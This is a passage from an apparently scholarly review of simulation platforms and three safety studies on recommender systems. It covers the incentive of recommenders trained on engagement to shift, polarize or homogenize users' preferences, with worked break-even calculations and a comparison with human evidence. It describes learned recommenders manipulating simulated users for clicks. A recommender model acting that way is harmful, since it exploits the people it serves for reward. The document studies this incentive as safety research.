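The oldest of the three main platforms, *RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018), simulates online advertising. It models a person who alternates between browsing a shop and visiting other websites, where the recommender picks a product to advertise. In the paper's example, a shopper looks at three products and leaves. She ignores an ad for a product she has not seen, then clicks on an ad for one she has, which takes her back to the shop. The recommender's reward depends on whether she clicks.

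The chance that a user clicks on an ad is

Φ = f(Λ + ε)

where Λ measures how likely the user is to look at the product without an ad, ε is a random difference between browsing and clicking, and f is an increasing function. Researchers can set the typical size of ε, and also how much repeated ads affect the chance of a click. A user can therefore tire of an ad. But Ie and colleagues point out that RecoGym does not let developers write their own rules for how a user's state changes, which all three safety studies needed.

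RecSim does allow this. A developer writes a user model, a model of the available items, a choice model and a *transition model*, which is RecSim's term for the rule that updates the user. The transition model has the form

P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ)

where z is the user's state, A is the slate and c is the user's choice. The new state can depend on everything the recommender showed, including items the user ignored. This matters because the users in all three safety studies change in response to what they see, whether or not they click on it.

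In RecSim's *interest-evolution* environment, each user has a limited amount of time and an interest in each topic, scored from −1 to 1. Some topics have better items on average, and items that appeal to the user use up less of their time. In one version of the rule for updating interests, reading about a topic changes the user's interest I in it by y·(1 − |I|)·|I|, where y is a setting between 0 and 1. With y at 0.3, an interest of 0.5 changes by 0.075, while an interest of 0, −1 or 1 does not change.

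RecSim's *long-term satisfaction* example models changes in users' satisfaction rather than their preferences. Its items range from "chocolate", which gets high engagement immediately, to "kale", which gets less but tends to make users more satisfied over time. *FedSlate* (2024) reuses the example and makes satisfaction an S-shaped function of the user's net exposure to kale. The example could be used to test whether a recommender plans ahead, but it cannot represent a user who acquires a taste for chocolate.

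### A preference shift presented as a success

The developers of RecSim had already used it to train recommenders that changed people's interests. In one study, simulated users began with some interest in low-quality topics, and their interests shifted to higher-quality topics if the recommender learned which topics had more long-term value. Ie and colleagues describe the result as evidence that planning ahead with reinforcement learning can greatly increase engagement.

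The successor platform has a similar example. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, represent a user's interests as a point S and an item as a point F. The closer an item is to the user's interests, the more likely the user is to pick it. After the user consumes it, their interests become

S + λ·q·(F − S) + random noise

where q is the item's quality, from −1 to 1, and λ sets how fast interests change. Suppose gardening is at 0 and politics at 1, Dana starts at 0, and λ is 0.1. Ignoring the noise, ten political articles with a quality of 0.8 would take her 57 percent of the way to politics. An article with a quality of −0.8 would push her away from it.

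Mladenov's group trained a recommender on batches of 1,000 such users over 100 steps. They explain that the recommender has an incentive to recommend items from high-quality topics, which gradually "nudge the user's interests toward such topics", even though this lowers engagement at first if the user currently prefers something else. The same trade-off arose when Carroll's long-horizon recommender moved users to 270°. Mladenov and colleagues treat this trade-off as an ordinary planning problem, and they plot the time users spent on content but not the changes in their interests.

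The two groups judge similar behaviour differently mainly because they made different assumptions about the preferences that the recommender moves users towards. In RecSim NG, it moves users towards topics that the designers have defined as better. In the Carroll environment, users with preferences at 270° choose less randomly, but the designers don't define those preferences as better. A recommender scored on engagement has an incentive to move users in both cases, and its score doesn't depend on which preferences the designers call better.

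### Which needs could a platform have met?

The two Google platforms could have met most of the safety studies' technical needs, though sometimes only with extra work:

| Need | RecSim | RecSim NG |
|---|---|---|
| A custom rule for preference changes | Yes | Yes |
| True preferences that only the researcher can read | Yes | Yes |
| Exact beliefs about hidden preferences | Researcher must add this | Partly |
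| Tabular Q-learning | Yes, for small problems | Researcher must add this |
| A learner trained without rewards | Yes | Yes |
| A readership whose make-up changes | With a workaround | Yes, with a custom model |
| Parallel copies for population-based training | Yes, as separate runs | Yes |
| Users whom recommendations cannot influence | Yes | Yes |

The need to read simulated users' preferences did not rule out existing platforms. RecSim passes a user's full state to the choice model but shows the recommender only the parts the developer has made visible. Mladenov and colleagues likewise require the simulator to have access to every variable, even those the recommender cannot observe.

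Exact inference, the benchmark for Carroll's neural network, would have taken more work on an existing platform. RecSim generates histories but does not calculate their probabilities. RecSim NG does, and its list of components includes exact inference for variables with a finite number of values, such as the 36 directions on Carroll's circle. But its developers warned that the first release would not include every listed component.

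They also tried a simpler version of the problem that Carroll's group worked on. They generated histories from simulated users, then used those histories to recover each user's hidden interests and sensitivity to changes in recommendation quality. This worked, but the interests never changed, and the learning program started with the correct form of the user model. Carroll's network had to learn how preferences changed without being given the correct form.

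Kasirzadeh and Evans could have taken much of their recommender from RecSim, which includes tabular Q-learning and a component that counts how often the recommender has shown each topic and how often the user has clicked on it. With their three news sources as the topics, this component would produce the six counters they used.

The researchers would still have needed to check that the algorithm had learned a good policy, because an algorithm that provably converges in the long run may be far from the best policy when training stops. In a RecSim test where users had fixed, hidden interests that were important to their choices, tabular Q-learning got clicks on 20.2 percent of recommendations, compared with 15.0 percent for random recommendations, 23.3 percent for a version of Q-learning with a neural network and 25.2 percent for a simple bandit algorithm. When interests mattered less, tabular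 Q-learning barely beat random recommendations, with 8.2 percent against 7.9.

The news service by Krueger and colleagues is the hardest to fit into RecSim. Its recommenders learn to predict clicks and receive no reward, whereas RecSim requires every environment to have a reward function. This is a minor problem, since the program could always return a reward of zero and the learner could ignore it. A bigger problem is that RecSim originally simulated one user at a time and assumed that recommendations to one user did not affect others, but in the news service, what one reader sees affects who visits next.

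Krueger's group could have treated the whole readership as a single "user" in Google Research's *RecSim* (2019). That user's hidden state would contain the ten loyalties and 100 interests, and its visible state would be the type of reader visiting. RecSim's code repository also gained templates for environments with several users in December 2019. For population-based training, the group could have run 20 copies of the program and written code to rank and copy the recommenders. Neither platform would have helped with the group's two unit tests, which have no users or items.

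Simulating users whom recommendations cannot influence would have been easy on an existing platform. In RecSim, the transition model can leave the user unchanged, and in RecSim NG, researchers can vary how fast interests change, from not at all to very quickly. RecSim NG also makes it easy to compare myopic and long-horizon recommenders. But Kasirzadeh and Evans could have run the comparison they left out just as easily in their own code.

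### Why they may have preferred their own code

The most plausible explanation is that a platform would have saved the researchers little work. Each group mainly needed a particular rule for how preferences change, and would have had to write that rule on any platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule is a single multiplication with a cap, and the news service needs only four updates per visit. Carroll's rule is more complicated, but none of the platforms' ready-made examples has users who choose new preferences to suit the feed they expect.

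Using RecSim would also have taken work. Its installation instructions from December 2019 require TensorFlow 1.15, the last 1.x release of Google's machine learning library, and a separate reinforcement learning package installed directly from its code repository. Researchers who started from the interest-evolution environment would have had to remove the time limits and differences in quality, or show that these did not cause their results.

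Some researchers argued at the time for simple, purpose-built users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, but that researchers can design users to probe extreme cases. This is a good defence of the safety studies' simple users, but not an argument against platforms. Ie and colleagues also favoured stylized users. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) wrote in a post announcing RecSim that accurately simulating all of a user's behaviour was not an explicit goal.

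Another objection, from *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021), is that platforms built for reinforcement learning are typically not ideal for simulating complex, varied populations or the behaviour that emerges from them. This might apply to Krueger's changing readership, but hardly to the five separate readers of Kasirzadeh and Evans. Some researchers who worried about the effects of recommenders did use existing platforms. *FEBR* (2021), which uses expert judgements to recommend beneficial content, tested its method on RecSim's interest-evolution users.

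### What the separate environments cost

Short rules have an advantage because a reader can use them to calculate what a recommender gains by changing a user's preferences. But the calculation applies to the simulation only if the published rules match the program, and the inconsistencies in all three papers leave that in doubt.

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a simulation tool for studying the social effects of recommenders, warned that separately built simulations make researchers repeat each other's engineering work, and that bugs become more likely as the systems get more complex. With a shared tool, readers could have run the environment to see which version of the misprinted equation was right, although the tool would not have prevented the misprint. Publishing the code for a custom environment, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did, also lets readers run it and check the equations.

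Reuse has been limited. Farquhar's group adapted the news service but changed how its simulated readers click, so even these two sets of results are hard to compare.

Comparing results across the three studies is harder still. Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31 percent in Carroll's environment, and polarization raised clicks by an estimated 6 percent in another study. The two studies used different learning algorithms, history lengths and standards of comparison, so the larger gain does not show that Carroll's users were easier to exploit. Training Carroll's algorithm on the five news readers, and Q-learning on a simplified version of Carroll's users, would help separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the users.

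A common platform would have made such swaps easier, because RecSim environments use a standard interface that works with many reinforcement learning programs. But it would not have provided a common benchmark by itself. Ie and colleagues advised against using their example environments as benchmarks, except for research on the specific behaviour that each one models. The safety researchers would still have had to agree on a set of users and a way to measure preference shifts.

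### Have newer simulators closed the gap?

Newer simulators can show users much more realistic content, but this does not necessarily make preferences easier to study. *SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues) simulates human behaviour to train recommenders by reinforcement learning, partly because training on real people is expensive. In *AlignUSER* (2026), language models play the users. They see pages of films, games or books with titles and short descriptions, and can click an item for more detail. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) uses almost the same simulator.

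Both platforms let researchers swap one recommender for another, and one built-in option recommends items at random. Researchers could therefore run a comparison similar to Carroll's natural preference shift by giving some copies of a simulated person random recommendations and other copies a trained recommender's choices. They could compare the copies' clicks but not their preferences, because the simulator's state is the text of a page, which does not include them.

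WebSim, the experiment platform in *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), likewise stores recent interactions, saved recommendations, and counts of what users saw and clicked. A real company would have much the same information. Any preferences would have to be in the simulated user that a researcher connects to the platform.

If the simulated user is a language model, researchers cannot look up its preferences as a number that determines its choices. They can read the description of the person the model is playing and any memory of earlier pages, and they can ask the model what it likes. But its answers are also behaviour that researchers have to interpret, and they may not match what the model would click. Researchers could still test predictions of clicks, but unlike Carroll's group, they would have no true preferences to compare with their estimates.

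Switching off the recommender's influence on preferences is also less precise with a language model. In an equation, a researcher can fix the preferences and leave everything else alone. Deleting a language model's memory of previous pages would stop those pages from affecting the simulated user's tastes, but it would also stop the simulated user from getting bored or avoiding a film it had just watched. The older platforms based on equations are still the better fit for experiments that depend on knowing a user's true preferences.

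## Which design choices made the incentive to manipulate visible?

By writing their own simulated users, the researchers could decide how much a recommender would gain from changing them, and how easy the change would be to notice. All three groups wrote users whom recommendations can change, but they differed in how the change happens, how soon it pays off and what resists it:

| Design choice | News service (Krueger) | Political news (Kasirzadeh and Evans) | Circle of tastes (Carroll) |
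|---|---|---|---|
| How recommendations change users | The top article raises interest in its topic and affects how often that type of reader visits | An article from the opposing side makes readers keener on their own side | Users adapt their tastes to the feed they expect |
| Which users raise the score | Readers with one dominant interest | Polarized readers | Users near 270° |
| Time for a change to pay off | Hundreds of steps | 30 recommendations | Probably ten steps |
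| What resists the change | Nothing outside the recommender | Only a cap on clicks | Attachment to old tastes and a natural drift towards 80° |
| What the researchers can read | Loyalties and interests | Chances of clicking on each source | Preferences |
| Main comparison | With and without population-based training (PBT) | Readers who can be polarized and a centrist who can't | Long-horizon, myopic and random recommenders |

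In the news service, PBT ranks recommenders every ten steps, and readers' interests change very little in that time. Showing politics ten times to a type of reader equally interested in everything would raise their chance of clicking on it from 10 percent to about 10.3 percent. These shifts can affect the rankings only because the same readers carry over from one interval to the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans start every episode with a fresh reader, so any gain from polarizing that reader has to come within 30 recommendations.

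Carroll's users are the only ones whose own tendency works against the recommender. This makes them harder to move to 270°, but the recommender's influence is easier to see because users who get random slates drift the other way. If the researchers had put the only peak at 270°, users might have ended up there under any recommender, and the researchers would have had to compare how fast they arrived. Carroll and colleagues also started all their users near 130° to make the results easier to interpret.

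Ashton and Franklin point out that when a recommender that keeps learning gets better results, it may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. In a simulation, researchers can check which of these happened because they can read users' preferences.

### When does influence pay?

Suppose a recommender has H recommendations to make and expects q clicks from each if it caters to the user's present tastes. It could instead use the first k recommendations to change the user, at a cost of c clicks each, and then expect q′ clicks from each of the others. Its expected totals are

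without influence: Hq

with influence: k(q − c) + (H − k)q′

Influence therefore pays when

(H − k)(q′ − q) > kc

The left side is what the recommender gains after the change, and the right side is what it gives up to cause it.

For the strong-left reader of political news, q is 0.4 and each right-wing article loses the recommender 0.3 clicks. With the average polarization factor, seven of these articles raise q′ to 0.58. Over 30 recommendations, the recommender gains 23 × 0.18, or about 4.2 clicks, and loses 7 × 0.3, or 2.1.

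The condition also gives the shortest horizon at which influence pays:

| Influence | Cost per step | Gain per later step | Shortest horizon that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right-wing article for the strong-left reader | 0.30 | 0.022 | 15 |
| Seven right-wing articles for the same reader | 0.30 | 0.18 | 19 |
| One slate centred on 270° for a user at 130° | 0.94 | 0.22 | 6 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that β at 130° is 0.5, as before, and that a single slate moves the user all the way.

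The two environments could not have swapped horizons, because over ten recommendations a recommender would on average lose clicks by polarizing the strong-left reader, however many right-wing articles it showed. Ten steps are enough on the circle, but only if the recommender moves the user quickly or loses little reward in doing so. Two slates centred on 270° would leave it slightly worse off than if it had left the user alone. A slate centred only 60 degrees from the user's tastes loses about 0.21 instead of 0.94, so a recommender could show several of those and still come out ahead.

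These figures assume that the user stays changed. Suppose instead that other influences pull the strong-left reader back towards their old habits after the seven articles, so that a fixed share of the gain fades with each recommendation. If that share is above about 7 percent, the total gain by the end of the episode is too small to make up for the loss from showing the seven articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans left such outside influences to future work, along with longer episodes and more complex preferences.

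If there is no last recommendation but later clicks count for less, the condition becomes

γᵏ > c / (c + q′ − q)

For the seven right-wing articles, influencing the user is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.93. When γ is 0, the learner is myopic and only the immediate reward counts. That reward is q − c with influence and q without it, so the learner has no incentive to influence the user if c is greater than zero.

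### Why costly influence is easier to recognize

A myopic learner may still change its users if doing so doesn't reduce its immediate reward. Influence is easier to recognize in what Krueger and colleagues call an *incentive-opposed* environment, where the behaviour that increases later reward reduces immediate reward. They focused on the main version of their prisoner's dilemma, which is incentive-opposed, because it can show an incentive strong enough to change a learner's behaviour.

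The political news environment is also incentive-opposed. Left-wing readers rarely click on right-wing articles, so a recommender that optimized only for the next click would stop showing them these articles once it had identified their leaning. A long run of such articles therefore suggests that the recommender is optimizing for something else. The lost clicks alone don't prove this, because a recommender also loses clicks when it tries different sources to identify the reader's leaning. Timing helps distinguish the two explanations, since articles shown for identification should become rarer as evidence builds up.

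In the news service, showing readers their favourite topics usually serves them well and also strengthens those interests. A recommender would therefore show those topics whether or not its training favoured changing readers. PBT can make readers change faster or further, but no single recommendation shows whether the incentive is present.

Krueger's group therefore had to compare amounts of shift, so it needed matched random seeds and a comparison at equal accuracy. A more distinctive sign of the incentive to manipulate would have been a recommender that showed unpredictable readers articles they didn't want, so that those readers made up a smaller share of later visits. The recommender would be less accurate on the visits when it showed those articles, much as right-wing articles lose clicks from left-wing readers. The group measured the total change in interests and in the readership,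 neither of which separates this behaviour from the side effects of good predictions.

On the circle, influencing users lowers engagement at first, but Carroll and colleagues did not report engagement at each step. Their evidence is where users ended up under recommenders that gave different weights to later engagement.

### What happens if each mechanism is switched off?

Researchers can also find out what an environment rewards by removing one part at a time and asking what a recommender could still gain.

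The simulated news service has two rates that can be set to zero: the rate at which readers' loyalty changes and the rate at which their interests change, α₂. If α₂ is zero, readers' interests never change, but a recommender can still benefit if predictable types of reader become more common. It would then have an incentive to change the makeup of its audience without changing anyone's preferences. Most of the published effect might remain, since it appeared only when loyalty changed faster than interests.

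If α₁ is zero instead, each type's share of visits stays the same. A recommender could still make readers more predictable by concentrating their interests, so the incentive would remain. It is less clear whether PBT would reveal it, because the effect disappeared when interests changed too quickly relative to loyalty. If both rates are zero, neither the readership nor its interests can change, so PBT can only select for better predictions.

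For political news, setting the polarization factor to 1 completely removes the incentive to manipulate. The recommender went through three phases with left-wing readers: identifying them, satisfying them, and polarizing them. With the factor at 1, only the polarizing phase should disappear.

This happens before the factor falls to 1. If the recommender has already identified a strong-left reader and has all 30 recommendations left, polarization is worthwhile when each right-wing article raises the chance of a left-wing click by more than about 2.6 percent. If it has used eight recommendations to identify the reader, the threshold is about 3.6 percent. The simulation's average is 5.5 percent, so Kasirzadeh and Evans made polarization worthwhile for the recommender, but not by a wide margin.

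On the circle, the equivalent step is to make users' choices equally random wherever their tastes lie. If β is 1 for everyone, a slate centred on a user's tastes gives an engagement of 0.74 wherever those tastes are, and 270° loses its advantage. The tastes of users who see equal amounts of everything would also wander at random instead of drifting towards 80°.

A small incentive would remain because the recommender has only six slates, about 60 degrees apart. A user whose tastes lie halfway between two slates has an engagement of 0.70 with either, and moving that user 30 degrees would gain 0.04 per step. Most users start much closer to a slate. The paper's list of slate centres is inconsistent, but 130° is 10 degrees from the nearest centre on either reading, and closing that gap would gain less than 0.01.

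A recommender could also benefit from keeping users' tastes in one place, wherever that is, because it can choose better slates when it can predict them. A long-horizon recommender might therefore still hold users together, but it would gain little by moving them to the far side of the circle. If users still gathered at 270°, the cause would have to be something other than β.

Equal randomness would not remove the incentive on a real platform. Carroll's group mention that some preferences may also be easier to satisfy because more content is available for them, or because strong preferences produce more engagement than neutral ones. Their simulation spreads content evenly around the circle, so it leaves out differences in available content.

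### Were the results built in?

All three groups assumed that recommendations can change users' preferences and that some of these changes raise the recommender's score. A sceptic could say that they built a reward for manipulation into a small simulation, trained a program to look for rewards, and reported that it had found this one. Kasirzadeh and Evans partly concede this, writing that their simulation was valuable in showing that a recommender can exploit user tampering, but contributed less to understanding how this would happen in a real setting.

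The experiments tested whether a particular learner would exploit the opportunity to manipulate, which the assumptions do not settle. The objection is strongest against the political news study, because Kasirzadeh and Evans chose an algorithm that reliably approaches the best policy, and anyone can work out from the click rates that the best policy involves polarizing readers. It was still uncertain whether the algorithm would find a gain of about 6 percent when it had to infer who was reading from a few clicks. It found the gain every time they retrained it.

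The objection is weaker against the Krueger study. The researchers did not reward individual recommenders for changing readers, and they could not simply calculate what PBT would select for. Some of the results also went against what they wanted, such as the failure of context swapping in the news service. Carroll's study falls in between. Its designers made sure that long-horizon training would lead to manipulation, but they gave the myopic recommender no incentive to move users towards 270°, and it did so anyway.

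The main defence is that these experiments are existence proofs, which need only one case. One simulated reader, even an atypical one, is enough to refute the claim that a standard learning algorithm will never give up clicks to change its users unless a programmer tells it to. Similarly, one failure with PBT refutes the claim that training each learner myopically is always enough to hide an incentive.

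An existence proof does not show how often the conditions for manipulation occur. That depends on how much reward a recommender on an actual platform loses by influencing users, how much the influence raises later clicks, and how long it lasts. The designers of a simulation have to assume these values. Kasirzadeh and Evans overstate what their experiment shows when they say it supports their claims about commercially dominant recommender designs. Their causal diagram may apply to those systems, but an arrow in it can represent an effect too weak to make up for the reward lost in producing it.

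### Simple models and realistic ones

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of simulation, one of which can be useful without closely resembling the real world. The other kind is illustrated by a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam and calibrated with measurements from the bay. Tests on the model suggested that the dam would not improve the water supply and would badly damage the ecology. The engineers had to reproduce the bay's relevant conditions because they wanted to predict what would happen there.

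The other example is Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation. It leaves out almost everything about real housing, but shows that individuals' preference for neighbours like themselves is alone enough to segregate a whole population. Winecoff and colleagues argue that control matters more than realism in this kind of simulation, and that misguided attempts at realism can make it harder to tell what caused the result. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) defends simulation on similar grounds, arguing that real datasets and live systems differ in too many ways at once, while simulated ones can differ only in the ways a researcher selects.

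The experiments on whether a learner exploits its influence resemble Schelling's model, so their polarization rule can be crude, provided that readers know exactly what it is. Carroll's proposal to forecast preference shifts before deployment has to meet the bay model's standard, because a company would use the forecasts to decide what to show real people. The same simulated users can show that manipulation is learnable and still be poor evidence that the forecasts would work.

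Failure in a simulation is also more informative than success. According to *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), good performance in simulation does not justify claiming that a recommender would do well in the real world, but simulations can catch many problems that would otherwise appear only after deployment. If a company tested its own recommender and found that it manipulated simulated users, that would be a reason to investigate. If it didn't manipulate them, the explanation might be that its designers had written users whose preferences it gained nothing by changing.

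### How much depends on the measure and the settings?

Winecoff's group are much more critical of how researchers use simulations in practice. They compare four simulation studies of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two of the studies attribute filter bubbles to the algorithms, and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. Some measure whether each person's consumption narrows, while others measure whether different people become more alike. One study measured both and found that recommendations could prevent the narrowing while making people more alike.

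Winecoff's group also tried to reproduce a 2018 simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, which measured how much pairs of similar users overlapped in what they consumed. The original study paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their preferences. Winecoff's group at first paired them by their true preferences, a difference of one line of code out of hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than an ideal recommender would when pairs were based on estimated preferences, but two of the main algorithms made them less alike when pairs were based on true preferences.

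The three safety studies share a problem with how they measure change. Krueger's group measured changes in users' interests by cosine distance, which gives 1.77 for moving a user from 130° to 270° on Carroll's circle. The same measure barely registers the effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe as polarization. In their study, seven right-wing articles raise the strong-left reader's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40 to 58 percent, but the cosine distance between the reader's old and new click rates is only about 0.005. The distance is small because this reader already favoured left-wing articles, and the measure registers changes in the balance of interests but not in their overall strength.

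The settings matter as well as the measure. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) separates the uncertainty that comes from random draws within a simulation from uncertainty about which settings best match the world. Researchers can reduce the second kind by fitting a simulation to real data, but can't eliminate it. Krueger's 20 trials and Carroll's 1,000 simulated histories address only random variation. By trying other rates of change, Krueger's group also found a condition under which their result held. After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans added readers with different starting preferences but the same polarization rule, so they tested a narrower range of possibilities.

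Later work makes similar criticisms. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) says that modelling choices critically affect simulation results. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a review of recommenders that act as agents, warns that small errors in how simulated users respond can compound over a long horizon. In the political news environment, for example, if each right-wing article raised the chance of a left-wing click by 3 percent instead of 5.5, showing the seven articles would gain the recommender about 2.1 extra clicks and lose it 2.1, leaving almost no incentive to show them.

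The same review warns that a simulator may reward a recommender for exploiting quirks of the simulation. This is a problem for the safety studies because they test whether a recommender would exploit the rules governing its users, and its behaviour can't show whether those rules describe people or are only quirks of the program. The review also warns that access to hidden information can make results too optimistic. Carroll's recommenders had such access through the preference estimates they received, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a recommender would learn to manipulate users as readily from clicks alone.

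Researchers can at least report which results hold when the settings change. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which uses language models to play users in twelve studies with partner organizations, varies both the user descriptions and the models to see which findings hold. Researchers could run a similar test for political news by retraining the recommender with polarization factors from 1 upwards and with episodes of different lengths. If the recommender stopped polarizing readers close to the calculated break-even points, that would be good evidence that it had been polarizing them to gain later clicks.

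## Do real people's preferences change as the simulated users' do?

Small differences in how people respond to recommendations can determine whether manipulating them improves a recommender's results. All three groups based their rules for how preferences change on research on people, but none of that research had measured the changes those rules describe.

### Does believing a headline make people want more like it?

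In the news service, putting a political article on top always makes the type of reader who sees it more interested in politics. Krueger and colleagues justify this with the illusory truth effect, citing *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018). They reason that seeing a fake story makes it seem more accurate and "thus presumably" increases future interest in it.

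In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, 409 people rated how interesting they found half of a set of statements. After about two minutes of other questions, they judged the accuracy of the whole set. They rated obscure trivia as more accurate if they had already seen it, whether or not it was true. Repetition did not make statements that nobody believes, such as "The earth is a perfect square," seem more accurate. Later experiments used fake-news headlines that had actually circulated, laid out as on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate later in the same session and a week afterwards, even if it carried a fact-checkers' warning or clashed with the reader's politics.

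The illusory truth effect is well supported. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which they call a small effect, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

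But these experiments measured belief, and the news service depends on a change in interest. A reader might believe a story more after seeing it again, yet find it less interesting. In the first Pennycook experiment, rating interest was just a task to make people read the statements. Nobody rated the same statement for interest twice, so the results don't show whether repetition makes people more or less interested.

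Krueger's group also extended the effect of repetition from claims to topics. Their simulation has only ten types of article, so any two political articles count as repetition. Ye and colleagues describe research in which repetition makes a statement seem truer only if its meaning stays the same, and ten different political stories would not meet that condition.

Even when repetition changes beliefs, it may not change behaviour. In an experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who had seen them once did (2.56 against 2.18 on average), but their intentions to get vaccinated were no different. However, Ye's group cite evidence that repetition can make people more willing to share false headlines, which is closer to what a platform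 would record.

According to *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, earlier exposure made headlines seem more accurate to people who had first rated them for interest, but not to people who had first rated them for truth. Someone scrolling through a feed is probably more like the first group, so this finding does not count against the news service. But it suggests that the strength of the effect depends on how people read, which the simulation leaves out.

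Krueger's group could have found better support in the *mere-exposure effect*, the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) review the evidence in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with various proportions. Each extra exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points.

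Other experiments in the same review found the opposite. People's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and their enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. In the news service, by contrast, interest in the topic shown can only grow.

### Paying people to follow the other side

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule partly on evidence closer to their subject, an experiment that Bail, Argyle and colleagues reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018).

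Bail's group surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a random selection $11 to follow a bot, an automated account, for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the opposing side. The researchers did not tell participants what it would post. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets. About 65 percent of the Democrats and 57 percent of the Republicans accepted the offer.

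The researchers measured opinions on policy before and after, using a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The table gives the estimated movement towards each party's own side:

| Participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the payment | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Those who followed the bot throughout | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Those who answered some questions correctly | 0.05 | 0.31 |
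| Those who answered every question correctly | 0.14 | 0.60 |

All the estimates for Republicans are statistically significant, and none of those for Democrats are. The larger estimates in the lower rows add little evidence, because they come mostly from attributing the same overall difference to fewer people. The last row is based on 66 Democrats and 53 Republicans. Bail and colleagues call 0.12 their most cautious estimate.

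This does not justify a rule in which both sides react equally strongly. The experiment supports a backlash among Republicans, but its result for Democrats is compatible with no effect. It also doesn't firmly establish that the parties differ, because the gap between 0.12 and 0.02 is only borderline statistically significant, judging from the published test statistics. Bail's group left out independents, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against the simulated centrist, who never changes.

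The simulated users' preferences also change much faster. Bail's participants could have seen about 720 tweets in a month, and the average Republican who received the offer moved by 0.12 points. The strong-left simulated reader reaches the highest allowed chance of clicking on left-wing articles after about twelve right-wing ones. The two scales measure different things, because a person can hold firmer opinions without clicking on more articles that share them. Still, Bail's experiment gives no evidence that a dozen articles would make anyone nearly twice as likely to click on articles from their own side.

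Another difference is that the simulated readers become more polarized by articles they ignore, whereas Bail's group paid people to notice the tweets and quizzed them every week. The researchers warn that unpaid Twitter users might ignore such messages. They also could not identify what caused the backlash. It may have come from seeing more politics of any kind, or from resentment of the prominent people whose messages the bot passed on.

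Later evidence is mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022) contrasts Bail's result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarization, or dislike of the other political side. The sources may explain the difference, since a newspaper is less likely than a rival politician to provoke its readers. The outcomes also differ, and someone could become more conservative on policy while disliking liberals less. Neither experiment measured how exposure to one side affects clicks on the other, which is what Kasirzadeh and Evans needed.

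Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model greatly simplified, but they also describe it as "rooted in authentic sociological findings". Those findings support the direction of the model's rule for changing preferences for one party on one platform, but not the rule's symmetry, speed or permanence.

### What supports the theory of chosen preferences?

The simulated users on Carroll's circle of tastes follow an economic theory in which people adopt the preferences they expect to serve them well. Curmei and colleagues describe the theory as supported mainly by how much it can explain. It accounts for conformism, closed-mindedness, and sour grapes, where people come to like something less because they can't have it.

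Sour grapes is the closest of these to what happens on the circle, where users drop tastes that they don't expect the feed to satisfy. But a theory can explain sour grapes and still be wrong about how people respond to a feed, and other theories may explain the same behaviour. Mere exposure would also make people conform, since they would come to like whatever those around them like.

Carroll and colleagues also added to the theory by making simulated users exaggerate whatever is most common in their feed. Availability bias is a reason to expect this, but they chose the exact amount of exaggeration, like the 90 percent weight on existing tastes, rather than measuring it. They write that they cannot guarantee their results would carry over to real users. They expect real people's preferences to depend on other beliefs, such as beliefs about the world, as well as on what people think the feed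 will contain.

If the theory of how preferences change is wrong, it would affect some results more than others. The forecasting method learns how preferences change from records of choices, so in principle it could learn a different rule from people whose preferences change differently. But the result that long-horizon training moves simulated users to 270° depends on the rule chosen for the simulation.

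### Three rules from psychology

Curmei's group wanted researchers to start from a documented psychological effect, turn it into a formula, and check whether the formula has plausible consequences. They tried this with three effects. In their simulation, a list of numbers, p, represents a user's preferences, and a list of the same length, v, represents each item. The simulation calculates the user's rating of an item by multiplying the matching numbers, summing the results and adding random noise. In what follows, a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast preferences change.

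Under **mere exposure**, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the recommender shows:

new p = p + a(v − p)

**Operant conditioning** is learning from reward and punishment, as when a rat presses a button more often because food follows. Here the reward is a pleasant surprise. The user compares each item with an expected rating, which is an average of past ratings that gives more weight to recent ones:

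s = arctan(rating − expected rating)

new p = p + a|s|(±v − p)

The sign in front of v is plus if the item was better than expected and minus if it was worse. A good surprise therefore pulls the user towards the item, and a bad one pushes them towards its opposite. (The printed formula for s subtracts in the other order, which would reverse this. The version here follows the paper's explanation.)

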